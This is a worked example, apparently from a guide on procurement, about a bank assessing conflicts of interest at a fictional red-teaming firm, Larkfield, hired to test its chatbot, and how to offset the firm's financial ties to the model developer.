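Suppose the bank is considering Larkfield, a fictional red-teaming firm with an annual income of $5 million. Larkfield quotes a fixed fee of $400,000, or 8% of that income, and has published a conflict-of-interest policy. It answers no to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, and none of its clients or their competitors owns a stake in it. The bank asks further questions and learns five more facts.

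| Fact about Larkfield | Treatment under AEF-1 | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of its income comes from the developer of the chatbot's model | Probably not control, but relevant to disclose | Ask a second firm to check findings about the model |
| Its founder left that developer 14 months ago | The employment question misses it; the general duty probably covers it | Have someone else review and sign the report |
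| A senior tester's brother owns shares in the developer | The specific questions miss it | Replace the tester |
| It sells a filter for $150,000 a year | Relevant to disclose | Agree that Larkfield will not sell the filter to the bank for two years |
| Its main investor also owns shares in a rival developer | A stake held by the rival itself would need disclosure; this one is less clear | Ask for the size of both holdings, and keep the investor away from the findings |

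The bank should also ask Larkfield to answer the AEF-1 checklist's questions about its ties to the model's developer, as well as its ties to the bank, because many of the findings may concern the developer's model. Otherwise, Larkfield could fill in the checklist as if the bank were the only system provider, since the bank is responsible for the chatbot.

METR's test gives different results for different parts of the report. A reasonable outsider would probably still trust Larkfield if it reported that the bank's search tool leaked addresses, because the leak would not be the model developer's fault. The same outsider would have materially less trust in a statement that the underlying model resisted every attack, since Larkfield earns $1.5 million a year from that developer.

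The bank can hire a second firm that earns nothing from the developer to repeat a fifth of the attacks on the model. At Larkfield's prices, that would add about $80,000 and bring the total to $480,000. The second firm should choose which attacks to repeat after Larkfield has submitted its results, and should also try some new attacks of its own.

Whether the bank should hire Larkfield on these terms depends on how it plans to use the report. If it mainly wants to find and fix leaks, Larkfield's knowledge of the developer's models could be worth the extra checking. If it wants to show a regulator or its customers that the model itself is safe, it should look for another firm, because a fifth of the attacks is too small a sample to make up for a tie that large.
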